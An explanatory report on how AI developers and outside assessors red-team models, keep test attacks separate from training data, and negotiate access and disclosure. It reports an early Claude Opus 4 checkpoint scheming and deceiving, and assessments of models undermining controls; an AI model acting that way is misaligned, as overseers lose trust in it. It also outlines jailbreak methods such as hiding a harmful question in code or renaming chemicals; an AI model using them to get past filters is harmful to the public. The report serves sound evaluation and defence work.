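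OpenAI's held-out GPT-Red attacks may be better evidence about GPT-5.6 than an outside team's old attacks that the model has since been trained on. But readers have to trust OpenAI's account of how it divided the attacks, whether the held-out half influenced any decisions, and how it judged the results. An outsider could check some of this without repeating the whole exercise. For organisations that can't easily find independent assessors, NIST recommends that independent experts review the results for completeness and accuracy. The reviewers would also need to see the training records to confirm that the test was separate from training. Even then, they might miss a kind of attack that the inside team never tried.

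Outside attackers with a clean test provide the most credible evidence, but their results can still be poor. They may have too little time, or attack in ways that real criminals wouldn't. Some may know the developer's earlier models so well that their success reflects their experience as much as the new model's weaknesses.

Published reports often make it easier to tell who attacked a model than whether the developer trained on the findings. Feffer and colleagues studied six exercises, including one at the 2023 DEF CON hacker conference, where attendees attacked several companies' models. Those attackers were plainly outsiders, but that doesn't reveal whether the companies later trained on what they found. Across the six cases, Feffer and colleagues often found it difficult to tell whether developers had adequately addressed the risks. They propose questions for future red-teaming reports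 to answer, including how many team members are internal and external, what incentives they have, and how the developer will check its fixes. The list doesn't directly cover which findings the developer has used for training, which a reader needs to know to place an exercise in the table.

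## On what terms do outside assessors work, and what becomes of their findings?

Outside assessors need an agreement with the developer to get more access than an ordinary user. That agreement affects what they can test, what the public gets to read, and how long the developer has to act on a finding before anyone else hears about it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers usually negotiate these agreements case by case and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. The public rarely sees the agreements, but in November 2026 OpenAI and several of its assessors published many of the terms of a new programme.

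### Assessors inside the company

Most outside assessors have tested models remotely, by sending prompts to a checkpoint that the developer hosts. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) examines a newer arrangement called an embedded assessment. The assessors get roughly the same access as an employee to the developer's systems, staff and documents, and they usually work in its offices. Inspectors already work this way in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

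Developers give familiar reasons for inviting outside assessors. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* mentions protection against "self-confirmation", and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, cites extra expertise.

The first embedded assessment took place in March 2026. One employee of METR, a non-profit that assesses the risks of advanced AI, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. The second followed OpenAI's Hugging Face incident in July. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating what its agents had done. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. There was also so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which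 were often unreliable.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators, and in September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised such evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the first four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, the non-profit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally.

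### Transluce's terms

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of the agreement. For six weeks from early December 2026, Transluce staff will study the tests that OpenAI uses to check a model's alignment after training, to find out how well those tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. They will be examining OpenAI's tests rather than attacking the model directly, although Transluce may also run some tests of its own.

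Transluce's staff get access to a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' written reasoning, a selection of OpenAI's alignment tests, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and documents in which OpenAI makes its case for safety. They can request more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions.

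Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, but OpenAI pays for the computing power and provides devices and a place to work. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* describes a similar policy: METR accepts no compensation for its assessments but uses model access and tokens that companies provide. Refusing a fee removes the most obvious reason to go easy on a developer, but an assessor can still want to be invited back. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027 and haven't finalised the details, so Transluce could lose that work if the relationship deteriorates.

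OpenAI must also approve the Transluce employees who take part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A company has good reason to check people who will see its unreleased models, but it could use the same power to keep out a knowledgeable critic.

Transluce has editorial control over its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI receives the report before publication and can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information, though Transluce can tell readers if the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Transluce also can't publish results about internal-only models. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives a complete, unredacted version, and Transluce can take disputes to it.

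Under these terms, OpenAI can use everything Transluce finds, while the public may see only part of it. Suppose Transluce discovers that an internal-only model conceals its mistakes and that OpenAI's tests fail to detect this. OpenAI can improve the tests or retrain the model, and the committee can read the evidence and press for action. The public won't hear about it from Transluce, even if the retrained model later goes on sale. Transluce's published terms don't cover whether OpenAI may train on the assessors' findings, or whether Transluce can publish results about an internal model after OpenAI releases it.

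METR accepted a similar arrangement for its first survey of several companies' internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public version. In return, METR got access to each company's most capable internal model and a wide range of information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR could not have learned most of this from public sources, so the public probably knows more than it would have otherwise. But readers of the public version can't tell what the companies withheld.

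### How far this falls short of an employee's access

Transluce acknowledges that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Critics of the programme think this breaks Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complains that the assessors have a very narrow scope and that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

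Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one of the larger assignments. Six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI, studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. The staff can speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo as explaining that it can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it, even in approved conversations, unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

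OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to talk to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, which OpenAI set up voluntarily, and considers the chosen organisations credible, but he agrees that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

How much the missing access matters depends on what an assessor wants to establish. To estimate how often a chatbot will forge a doctor's note, a red team mainly needs the chatbot, its filters and enough time. To find out whether engineers trained the chatbot on the test attacks, it would need training records and candid conversations with the people who kept them. An engineer might mention in passing that someone copied an old test set into the training data, and an assessor who can't follow up may never learn that the test is contaminated.

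The four assignments also serve different purposes. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed, and will set its own priorities within the agreed limits. Goodfire will help to monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make improvements, although it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz remarks that this looks a lot like contract work. Such work is legitimate, but a customer shouldn't take Goodfire's presence inside the company as evidence about the risk that remains in a released model.

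Two months before the programme began, the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of assessment organisations, published an open letter on how such work should be done. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists five conditions for credibility. More than 100 people signed it, including Transluce's chief executive. Transluce's terms meet some of the conditions better than others:

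| The Forum's conditions include | Transluce's published terms |
|---|---|
| No payment that depends on the findings | No payment at all from OpenAI, which covers the cost of computing |
| Several assessors with different expertise | Transluce is one of four organisations in the programme |
| Time-limited redaction, only to protect interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property | OpenAI can request redaction of any non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
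| Protection from retaliation, including secure funding | Not mentioned |
| Access equal to that of highly privileged employees | Access to selected models and tests, with OpenAI deciding on further requests |

The Forum would require OpenAI to justify a redaction by showing that publishing the detail could harm a particular interest. Under Transluce's agreement, OpenAI can ask to remove any detail that isn't already public, which covers most of what an embedded assessor learns. Transluce probably accepted these terms because it would otherwise have learned less, and it describes the pilot as a first step.

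### AEF-1

OpenAI told NPR that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations. The AI Evaluator Forum released a more general standard for outside assessments, AEF-1, in December 2025. Transluce's *Governance* page describes it as a standard and checklist, and according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), it covers independence, access and transparency. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot, and METR completed the checklist for its report on several companies' internal models.

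AEF-1 requires that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". It also requires the assessor to disclose potential conflicts of interest, such as shares in the developer or a competitor's stake in the assessor. Readers can see from the completed checklist how far the assessor depended on the developer, which helps them judge a result.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the checklist lets serious conflicts through. One of the checklist's questions is whether any of the people working on an assessment "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Someone who left the developer last month, or hopes to join it next month, can truthfully answer no. By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS treats competing interests as relevant if they occurred in the 48 months before an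 author submitted a paper.

Both situations have come up. One member of a METR team that assessed Anthropic was discussing a job there, and METR still answered no to the checklist question. Bak-Coleman cites METR's disclosures for this, so METR was evidently more open than the checklist required. Another METR researcher had left OpenAI before working on a report that assessed OpenAI, and the earlier job was not listed on that report's checklist.

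The rule about control has a similar gap, because it covers only control by the developer under assessment. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

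None of these examples shows that anyone changed a result to please a company. People who understand the most advanced models have often worked for the companies that build them, so a ban on past employment would exclude many of the best-qualified assessors. Asking assessors to disclose where they worked in the last few years would have a much smaller downside and would let readers judge for themselves. It would be harder to write a rule about the hope of future access, which Bak-Coleman considers another influence that AEF-1 can't address.

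The assessors also wrote the standard, AEF-1, by which readers are supposed to judge their independence. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, and METR staff contributed to AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, adds that many of the Forum's twelve member organisations share staff and receive money from the effective altruism movement, which has long been concerned with extreme risks from AI. Professions often write their own codes of conduct, but the more established ones usually also answer to an outside regulator.

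### What the reformers propose

Brundage and colleagues propose such a regulator for AI auditors, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit American companies' accounts. A non-profit "auditor of auditors" would set standards, subject to government approval, and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and observe a cooling-off period when they move to or from a developer. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for a developer to shop around for a lenient auditor. OpenAI's November protocols also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

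Under this proposal, each audit would be assigned one of four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence it can support. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all the most advanced AI. They want the leading developers to reach level 2 soon, which would require more access to non-public information and less trust in company statements. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at level 3 or 4.

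One of their proposals addresses retrained models. They point out that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because the developer may change the model or the software around it. Each finding should therefore include the conditions under which it holds, and should lapse automatically when those conditions no longer apply. A clean red-teaming result would include the name of the checkpoint and the filters in place. Once the developer replaced either, it could no longer cite the result as a description of the current product.

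Charnock and colleagues focus on assessors inside the company. They think assessors should get any information they ask for unless the developer gives a specific reason for refusing. The assessors would work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every three months. Developers could redact sensitive information within narrow limits, and the assessors would tell readers whether the redacted information mattered to the conclusions. By contrast, Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks, and OpenAI decides on each extra request.

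They also propose rules for what happens after a finding. The developer would make one senior employee responsible for responding to it, and serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board. The developer would then publish which recommendations it planned to adopt and report periodically on its progress. The assessors' reports would list the recommendations that the developer hadn't yet addressed. Because the assessors would remain after a repair, they could test whether it worked.

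Having outside assessors permanently on site takes up employees' time and exposes trade secrets, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge. Assessors who share an office with engineers for years may also become reluctant to embarrass them. The Defense Science Board described this trade-off between independence and interaction in 2003.

Some governments already have rules on outside assessment. Charnock and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits signatories to using qualified, independent external evaluators. Illinois requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with its AI safety law. However, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

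### Do companies act on what outsiders find?

The largest attempt to answer this is the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three colleagues published in November 2026. They gathered 449 assessment reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings, from which the researchers picked out 211 that described a problem with an identifiable model or developer and might count as a credible safety hazard under developers' own published safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk.

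For each of the 179 findings, they looked for a specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and explicitly attributed to the finding. A response could be a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. They found a response for 25 findings and none for the other 154 (86.0%).

The study didn't count a fix if the company made it without announcing it, or announced it without crediting the finding, so the 86% figure doesn't show that companies ignored that share of the serious problems outsiders found. The study would have reported the same figure if companies had made uncounted fixes for half of the 154 findings, and so acted on 102 of the 179 (57%), or if they had made them for all 154.

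Companies have understandable reasons to keep quiet about assessors' findings. A detailed description of a fix may help attackers get around it. If a company had already found the problem itself, it could not honestly credit the assessors. It may also prefer not to publicize a serious flaw in its model.

Conversely, the 25 documented responses may overstate the number of successful repairs, because an announcement shows that the company did something but not that the measure worked. The success rate for repairs could therefore be higher or lower than 14%, and the study wasn't designed to measure it.

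The study is much better evidence about what the public can check. The Belfer Center researchers conclude that there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond to outside findings in ways others can attribute and verify. An unannounced fix is better for the model's users than no fix, but later readers of the assessment can't tell whether the problem still exists or whether the developer trained on the attacks that exposed it. Another team might reuse those attacks as a test without knowing that the model was already trained on them.

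Casper and colleagues found some uptake in public policy for only 40 of the 211 findings, and binding action in only one case. After comparing AI assessment with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, they recommend formal procedures for responding to findings, verifying repairs and following up. The other two papers make similar proposals, as might be expected, since Casper co-wrote both.

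### Time to fix a finding before publication

In September 2026, OpenAI published principles it wants outside assessors to follow. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with external safety experts, wrote the document. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the principles would give developers time to fix the problems assessors find before the findings are published. The protocols for the November programme also include responsible disclosure periods.

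Security researchers have long followed a similar practice with ordinary software. They report a flaw privately, give the company time to release a fix, and then publish. The same reasoning applies to AI. If an assessor finds a prompt that makes a browser agent send out its user's passport number, publishing the prompt immediately would put every user at risk. A period of secrecy also lets the assessor safely give the developer full details.

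But a finding about a language model can be harder to confirm later, and harder to fix completely, than a software flaw. If a model was never released for download, only its developer can provide an old checkpoint, whereas other researchers can often install the old version of a program and confirm that the flaw was real. Retraining a model can also leave variations of the attack working, while a software repair often removes one identifiable error.

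Suppose an assessor makes 200 attempts to get forged documents from a chatbot in March, and eight succeed. The developer retrains the model in April, and the report comes out in May. A reader who tries the eight successful prompts finds that none of them works. The report's 4% success rate was accurate for the March version but doesn't apply to the retrained one. The eight failures don't establish the new version's rate either, and the same is true of any replay of old attacks.

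Even 200 new attempts would give only a rough estimate of the new success rate. If none of them worked, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, because at that rate 200 independent attempts would all fail about 5% of the time. So the developer could fairly claim an improvement, but not that the problem was gone.

The report is most useful to this reader if it names the version tested, describes the repair, and states whether the assessor also attacked the new version. The kind of repair affects where the March result still applies. If the developer added a filter without changing the model, the result may still apply to other products that use the same model without that filter. If the developer retrained the model, the result applies only to a version that most people can no longer use.

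Delays can also bias the public record. Developers need time to fix problems before the findings are published. If only the reports that reveal problems are delayed, they will come out after the developer has replaced the tested model, while clean results will come out when it is still on sale. A customer looking for evidence about current models would then find mostly good news, even if every report was accurate. Holding all reports for the same period would avoid this bias but would also delay the good news.

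Any waiting period needs a limit, or a developer could postpone an embarrassing report by taking longer to fix the problem. The Forum's letter calls for a time limit on redactions but doesn't set one for fixes.

### When outsiders test an early checkpoint

Because assessors often test a model while the developer can still change it, they may never attack the version people use.

The best-known example is Apollo's assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Apollo advised Anthropic not to release an early version, even internally, because it schemed and deceived so readily. Anthropic's own researchers had seen similar problems, and the company continued training and later released a different version. In the safety document for that release, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not rerun Apollo's exact tests on more recent versions. Its own investigations of similar scenarios had made it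 confident that the worst behaviour had largely gone.

That confidence may well have been justified, but the developer had measured the improvement itself, using different tests from the ones Apollo, an outside assessor, had used to measure the problem. Apollo's result alone would probably have led readers to overestimate the danger of the released model. Readers who knew only that Apollo had tested Claude Opus 4 before release might have assumed that Apollo had approved it.

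OpenAI says it did more for its o3 model. It told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that surveys AI companies about their safety practices, that it had worked with the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs. OpenAI gave its outside assessors early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. An assessor with both versions could compare them properly by attacking each with the same skill and effort. But OpenAI didn't specify which assessors tested which versions, so it is unclear whether either government institute found a problem in an early checkpoint and then checked the final version for it.

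The same assessor did test more than one version of GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page describes a July 2026 assessment that compared Sol with pre-release checkpoints and other recent OpenAI models on strategic deception, scheming and sabotage. Such a comparison can show whether a model improved during training, but not that outside findings caused the improvement. Showing that would also require OpenAI to disclose what it changed in response, which Apollo's description doesn't cover.

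Readers cannot confirm from public information that, in any of these cases, an outsider found a failure in an early checkpoint, the developer retrained the model because of it, and the same outsider then attacked the released version. This may have happened under agreements that keep the details private. One obstacle is lack of time, as when Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra.

Outsiders can avoid some of these problems by waiting until a model is public. METR occasionally does this without involving the developer, as with two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025. Such an assessor tests the version that people use, and the developer has no contractual right to redact or delay the report. But the assessor usually has no access to training records or staff, and by the time it finds a failure, the public has already been exposed to it.

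## Can one programme supply training data and still measure residual risk?

One red-teaming programme can supply training data and still measure residual risk, as long as the developer doesn't train a model on the attacks it will use to measure that model. The developer has to decide early which attacks to hold back, and then have new attackers test the finished model. Each way of keeping training and measurement separate has drawbacks and leaves gaps, so a developer usually needs several.

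### Choosing which attacks to hold back

The simplest method is to split the findings at random into training and test sets, but this puts variants of the same trick, such as the stage-play request for a doctor's note, in both sets. The model is then tested on tricks it was trained on.

Splitting by attack method is stricter. For example, all attacks framed as stage plays go into training, and the test contains only other methods, such as ciphers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Constitutional Classifiers* when they tested filters Anthropic had built to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical weapons. They set aside 5,681 test attacks that used only techniques and disguises absent from the automated variations in the training data.

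Splitting the data by attacker deals with red teamers' personal habits. A red teamer may use the same phrasing and kinds of story across several methods, and a model can learn to recognise them. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested the successors to these filters in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), using about 7,000 exchanges from red teamers whose work had never been used to train the new filters.

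Using both splits at once leaves many findings unsuitable for either training or the strictest test. If a developer holds back a fifth of the methods and a fifth of the attackers, and findings are spread evenly, 64% of findings involve no held-back method or attacker and can be used for training. Only 4% involve both a held-back method and a held-back attacker, as the strictest test requires. The other 32% involve just one of the two, so they are too similar to the training data for that test, but training on them would expose the model to what the test holds back. Real findings are less evenly spread. In Anthropic's 2022 exercise, for example, a small group of workers made most of the attacks.

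Even with a careful split between training and test attacks, the test is no longer independent if the developer uses it to make design choices. Cunningham and colleagues combined two detectors and chose the weight of each to minimise the attack success rate on the test set. This probably made little difference, since equal weights did nearly as well. Sharma and colleagues used their set of jailbreaks to choose how suspicious a message had to be before the filters blocked it. Using a separate set of attacks for such choices would have kept the test independent.

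### AILuminate's sealed test

A developer can avoid this temptation by letting an outside organisation keep the test. MLCommons, a non-profit association with company and university representatives on its board, does this with AILuminate, a benchmark that grades chatbots on 12 categories of harm. MLCommons paid three suppliers to write new prompts, then drew two sets of 12,000 at random from the same pool (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILuminate*, 2025). Developers can use one, the practice set, to look for problems. MLCommons keeps the other, the official set, confidential and has reserve prompts to rotate into it.

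MLCommons also keeps secret the models that judge the replies. A developer who had them could use them to filter a chatbot's replies, and the chatbot could then get a perfect score without being perfectly safe.

MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* asks developers not to train on the practice prompts, although they can run the practice test repeatedly while adjusting a model. After the official test, they receive only grades and are not told which prompts produced harmful replies. MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* forbid developers from publishing practice results. If a developer advertises an official grade, the product must have the same weights, system prompt and safety features as the version MLCommons tested. Breaking the rules can lead to a permanent ban.

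Drawing the practice and official prompts from one pool makes some overfitting detectable. If a chatbot gives harmful replies to 60 practice prompts and 120 official ones, the developer has probably overfitted to the practice set, because chance alone would almost never produce such a gap. The top grade allows harmful replies to at most 0.1% of prompts, or 12 of the 12,000.

The comparison doesn't reveal overfitting to features that the two sets share. A model that has learned the three suppliers' style will do well on both. The suppliers could also write several variants of one prompt, and a random draw may put variants of it in both sets. Prompts from a new supplier would be a better check.

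The official test can also leak while it is running. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, MLCommons has to send the secret prompts there, and they may end up in logs that the developer later uses for training. Ghosh and colleagues list this among the benchmark's risks.

A more basic limitation of a fixed set of prompts is that it doesn't adapt to the model being tested. AILuminate's prompts imitate people who ask directly for something harmful or know a few simple tricks. Ghosh and colleagues warn that an expert who adapted to a particular model would get harmful replies substantially more often. In a pilot study by the company PRISM Eval, an automated attacker raised the effectiveness of its prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. MLCommons now has a separate benchmark for jailbreaks.

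Keeping a test secret also does not widen the range of risks it covers. Of the 210 safety benchmarks Yu and colleagues reviewed, 81% tested only for risks their makers had defined in advance.

### Separate teams

A company can set up a similar arrangement internally. One team collects attacks for training. Another writes its own attacks, stores them where the first team can't read them, and reports only a success rate. This prevents anyone from accidentally copying test prompts into the training data. It also keeps engineers from choosing training examples with the test in mind, which can spoil the test even if no prompts are copied.

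If separate teams collect training data and measure residual risk, the company has to pay two groups of skilled attackers, and the measuring team can't immediately help its colleagues fix what it finds. The separation also weakens easily when colleagues talk or change teams. Someone who moves from collecting to measuring may keep trying methods that the model has already learned to resist, which makes the model look safer than it is.

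Sharing tools also weakens the separation between training and measurement. OpenAI, for example, used GPT-Red's attacks both to train and to test GPT-5.6. The measuring team should therefore use a different attacker and judge from the training team where it can. It should also report results rarely, because the trainers learn a little about the test from each success rate. The reusable holdout was designed to limit this problem.

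### What zero successes in 300 attempts proves

Old attacks, however well a developer splits or seals them, are no substitute for new attacks on the finished model. Suppose that, after the last round of training, testers make 300 fresh and independent attempts to get a forged document, and none succeeds. If the true success rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting it equal to 5% gives

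*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%.

If a red team makes 300 attempts and none succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 1%. If the true rate were higher than 1%, fewer than 5% of such tests would end without a success. The bound is roughly three divided by the number of attempts, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts.

The bound assumes that each attempt is an independent draw from one fixed distribution of attacks, but an adaptive attacker's fiftieth attempt depends on what happened in the first 49. For example, a chatbot might refuse to write a doctor's note but offer to write an obviously fictional one for a play. The attacker accepts, then asks for small corrections, one at a time, until the note would fool a school. A set of 300 attempts written in advance may not include any attack like this.

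If attacks that exploit a weakness of this kind always succeed but make up only 0.1% of the attacks testers might draw, there is a 74% chance that 300 random attempts will all miss it. An attacker who finds the weakness by studying the refusals can use it every time, which raises their success rate to 100%. The 1% bound was correct only for attacks drawn at random.

Testers can allow for adaptation by counting attackers instead of attempts. If 300 people each spent 40 hours on the model, changing their methods as they liked and sharing nothing, and all of them failed, the upper bound on the share of similar people who could succeed in 40 hours would be about 1%. The test would take 12,000 hours of work, and the bound still wouldn't cover more skilled people, longer campaigns or techniques nobody has invented yet.

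### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic combined these designs in its work on Constitutional Classifiers. The classifiers are filters that check users' messages to Claude and Claude's replies, and block anything that seems to give dangerous help with weapons. Their "constitution" is a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model uses it to generate training examples, and automated attacks supply more.

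Anthropic was mainly worried about universal jailbreaks, meaning strategies that each get detailed answers to nearly every question in a dangerous field. Someone making a chemical weapon would need many correct answers, so a trick that works on one question would be of limited use.

The first version went through these stages, described by Sharma and colleagues and by the company's announcement, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025):

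| Stage | System | Attackers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private bounty | Prototype | 183 active participants, over 3,000 hours | Nobody got answers to all ten questions with one jailbreak |
| Redesign | Smaller, cheaper filters that refuse far fewer harmless requests | None | None |
| Automated test | Redesigned filters | About 10,000 generated prompts | 4.4% succeeded, compared with 86% without filters |
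| Public challenge | Filters for chemical weapons, unchanged throughout | 339 people, about 3,700 hours | Four participants got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak |

The private bounty was a real assessment of the prototype. Anthropic invited 405 people, 183 of whom actively took part over two months, and offered up to $15,000 for each jailbreak report. It paid $95,000 for partial successes and survey responses. The participants came from outside the company, knew how the defence was built and could change their methods. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail a model without safeguards would give.

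But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, so the bounty tested a system that Anthropic could hardly have released. The redesigned filters raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points. Sharma and colleagues tried some of the bounty's attacks on filters made with the improved method, and very few worked. They caution that this result may be unrepresentative because the red teamers had never targeted that system.

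The automated test is closer to a development check than to an assessment of residual risk. Part of it used unfamiliar methods, but Anthropic had used its jailbreak data to set the filters' thresholds, and the prompts couldn't be adapted after a refusal.

The public challenge in February 2025 comes closest to being an assessment, because outsiders attacked the filters and Anthropic did not change them, even after people began to make progress. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, and Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total. Anthropic had run the challenge partly to improve the filters before using them in its products, and it planned to build what it learned into later versions. The winning attacks could therefore serve first as evidence about the 2025 filters and then as material for improving their successors.

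Anthropic points out that its attackers had an unrealistic advantage, because an automatic grader told them immediately whether an answer was detailed enough. A real criminal would have to try the instructions to find out. Outside the challenge, Anthropic could also investigate people who kept triggering the filters. But Anthropic chose the questions and grading rules itself, and the challenge covered only chemical weapons.

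The two human exercises also illustrate why failing to find a universal jailbreak doesn't rule one out. None of the 183 bounty participants found one. If they were an independent sample of attackers, that result would put an upper bound of 1.6% on the share of similar people who could. In the public challenge, one of 339 participants (0.3%) found one. The comparison is rough because the systems, questions and hours differed. But an exercise with 183 people will often miss a jailbreak that only one person in a few hundred can find, and that person can share it with everyone else.

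### The 2026 successor

Cunningham and colleagues began their redesign by attacking the old filters again, and found two weaknesses. Attackers could scatter a harmful question through computer code and have Claude reassemble it. They could also have Claude replace chemical names with harmless words, so that a filter that checked only the reply did not flag it. The new filters therefore check each reply together with the message that prompted it.

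Outside red teamers then attacked the old design and three newer ones. Cunningham and colleagues called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight questions:

| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
| Filter that reads message and reply together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 |
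| Cheap first filter, expensive second one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 |

The production version has the best rate, but this doesn't prove that it is stronger, because the rate is based on a single vulnerability. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of producing one or none. The real uncertainty is larger, because attempts by the same person resemble each other, the designs protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and prizes over time.

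Cunningham and colleagues also report how much work the attacks took, which a success rate doesn't measure. Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version and found one high-risk vulnerability. The person who found it needed 30 hours. The total includes unsuccessful work, so it is probably the better guide for a company deciding how much red teaming to buy, while the 30-hour figure is more relevant to the risk from a skilled attacker with a free week.

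Nobody in this final round found a universal jailbreak. The round could count as an assessment of the production version, since the attacks were new and the attackers could adapt, although Anthropic organised it and published the results. The result may not hold for all attackers. No bounty participant fully broke the earlier two-filter design either, but experts outside the bounty later found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools.

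### Testing the version that people use

Anthropic's private bounty also produced a false alarm that shows why testers need the complete product. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Investigation found that the filter had correctly flagged the harmful replies, but a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through before the reply stopped. A test of the filter alone, or of an installation without the error, would have missed this.

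MLCommons treats any change that affects a chatbot's replies, even a new system prompt, as creating a different system that needs its own test. This keeps customers from relying on a grade given to an older version. Applied strictly, the rule would require a full retest every time a company adjusted a filter, and some companies adjust filters so often that assessors would never catch up.

Brundage and colleagues suggest combining continuous automated checks with reviews triggered by a major release or a serious incident. This costs less, but somebody has to decide which changes are major. The programming error in the bounty would probably have looked minor to anyone reading a list of changes.

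### Should a developer leave a known failure unfixed?

The main objection to holding attacks back from training is that it leaves people exposed. If a company knows how to make its chatbot forge medical documents and doesn't train against the trick, other people bear the risk so that the company can get a more accurate measurement. This objection is convincing when the failure is serious. A developer that knows how to get instructions for a chemical weapon from its model should fix the problem, even if that makes the test less accurate.

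The developer can fix a failure that red teaming finds and still have a test. It records the result for the version that the testers attacked, fixes the failure, retires the attack as a test item, and replaces it with one that the training team has never seen. The retired attack remains useful for checking that the fix still works after later updates. The failure stays open only until the measurement is finished, which may take days. If it is too dangerous to leave open that long, the developer can fix it at once and restart the measurement on the new version.

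AILuminate's rule against showing developers their official failures is harder to defend when a failure is severe. Developers can use the practice prompts to find and fix similar failures, which is reasonable when the failures are mild and common. But if an official prompt drew working instructions for a bomb, MLCommons would have a record of a danger that the developer couldn't see, and the rule makes no exception for this. It would be better to disclose such a failure and use up one of the reserve prompts.

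Replacement attacks also have to be about as hard for the model to resist as the ones they replace. If a developer swaps in attacks that are easier to resist, the success rate will fall even if the model hasn't changed. Developers can check for this by running the old and new sets on the same version of the model. AILuminate partly accounts for differences in difficulty by comparing each chatbot with reference models that answer the same prompts, although its top grade uses a fixed threshold.

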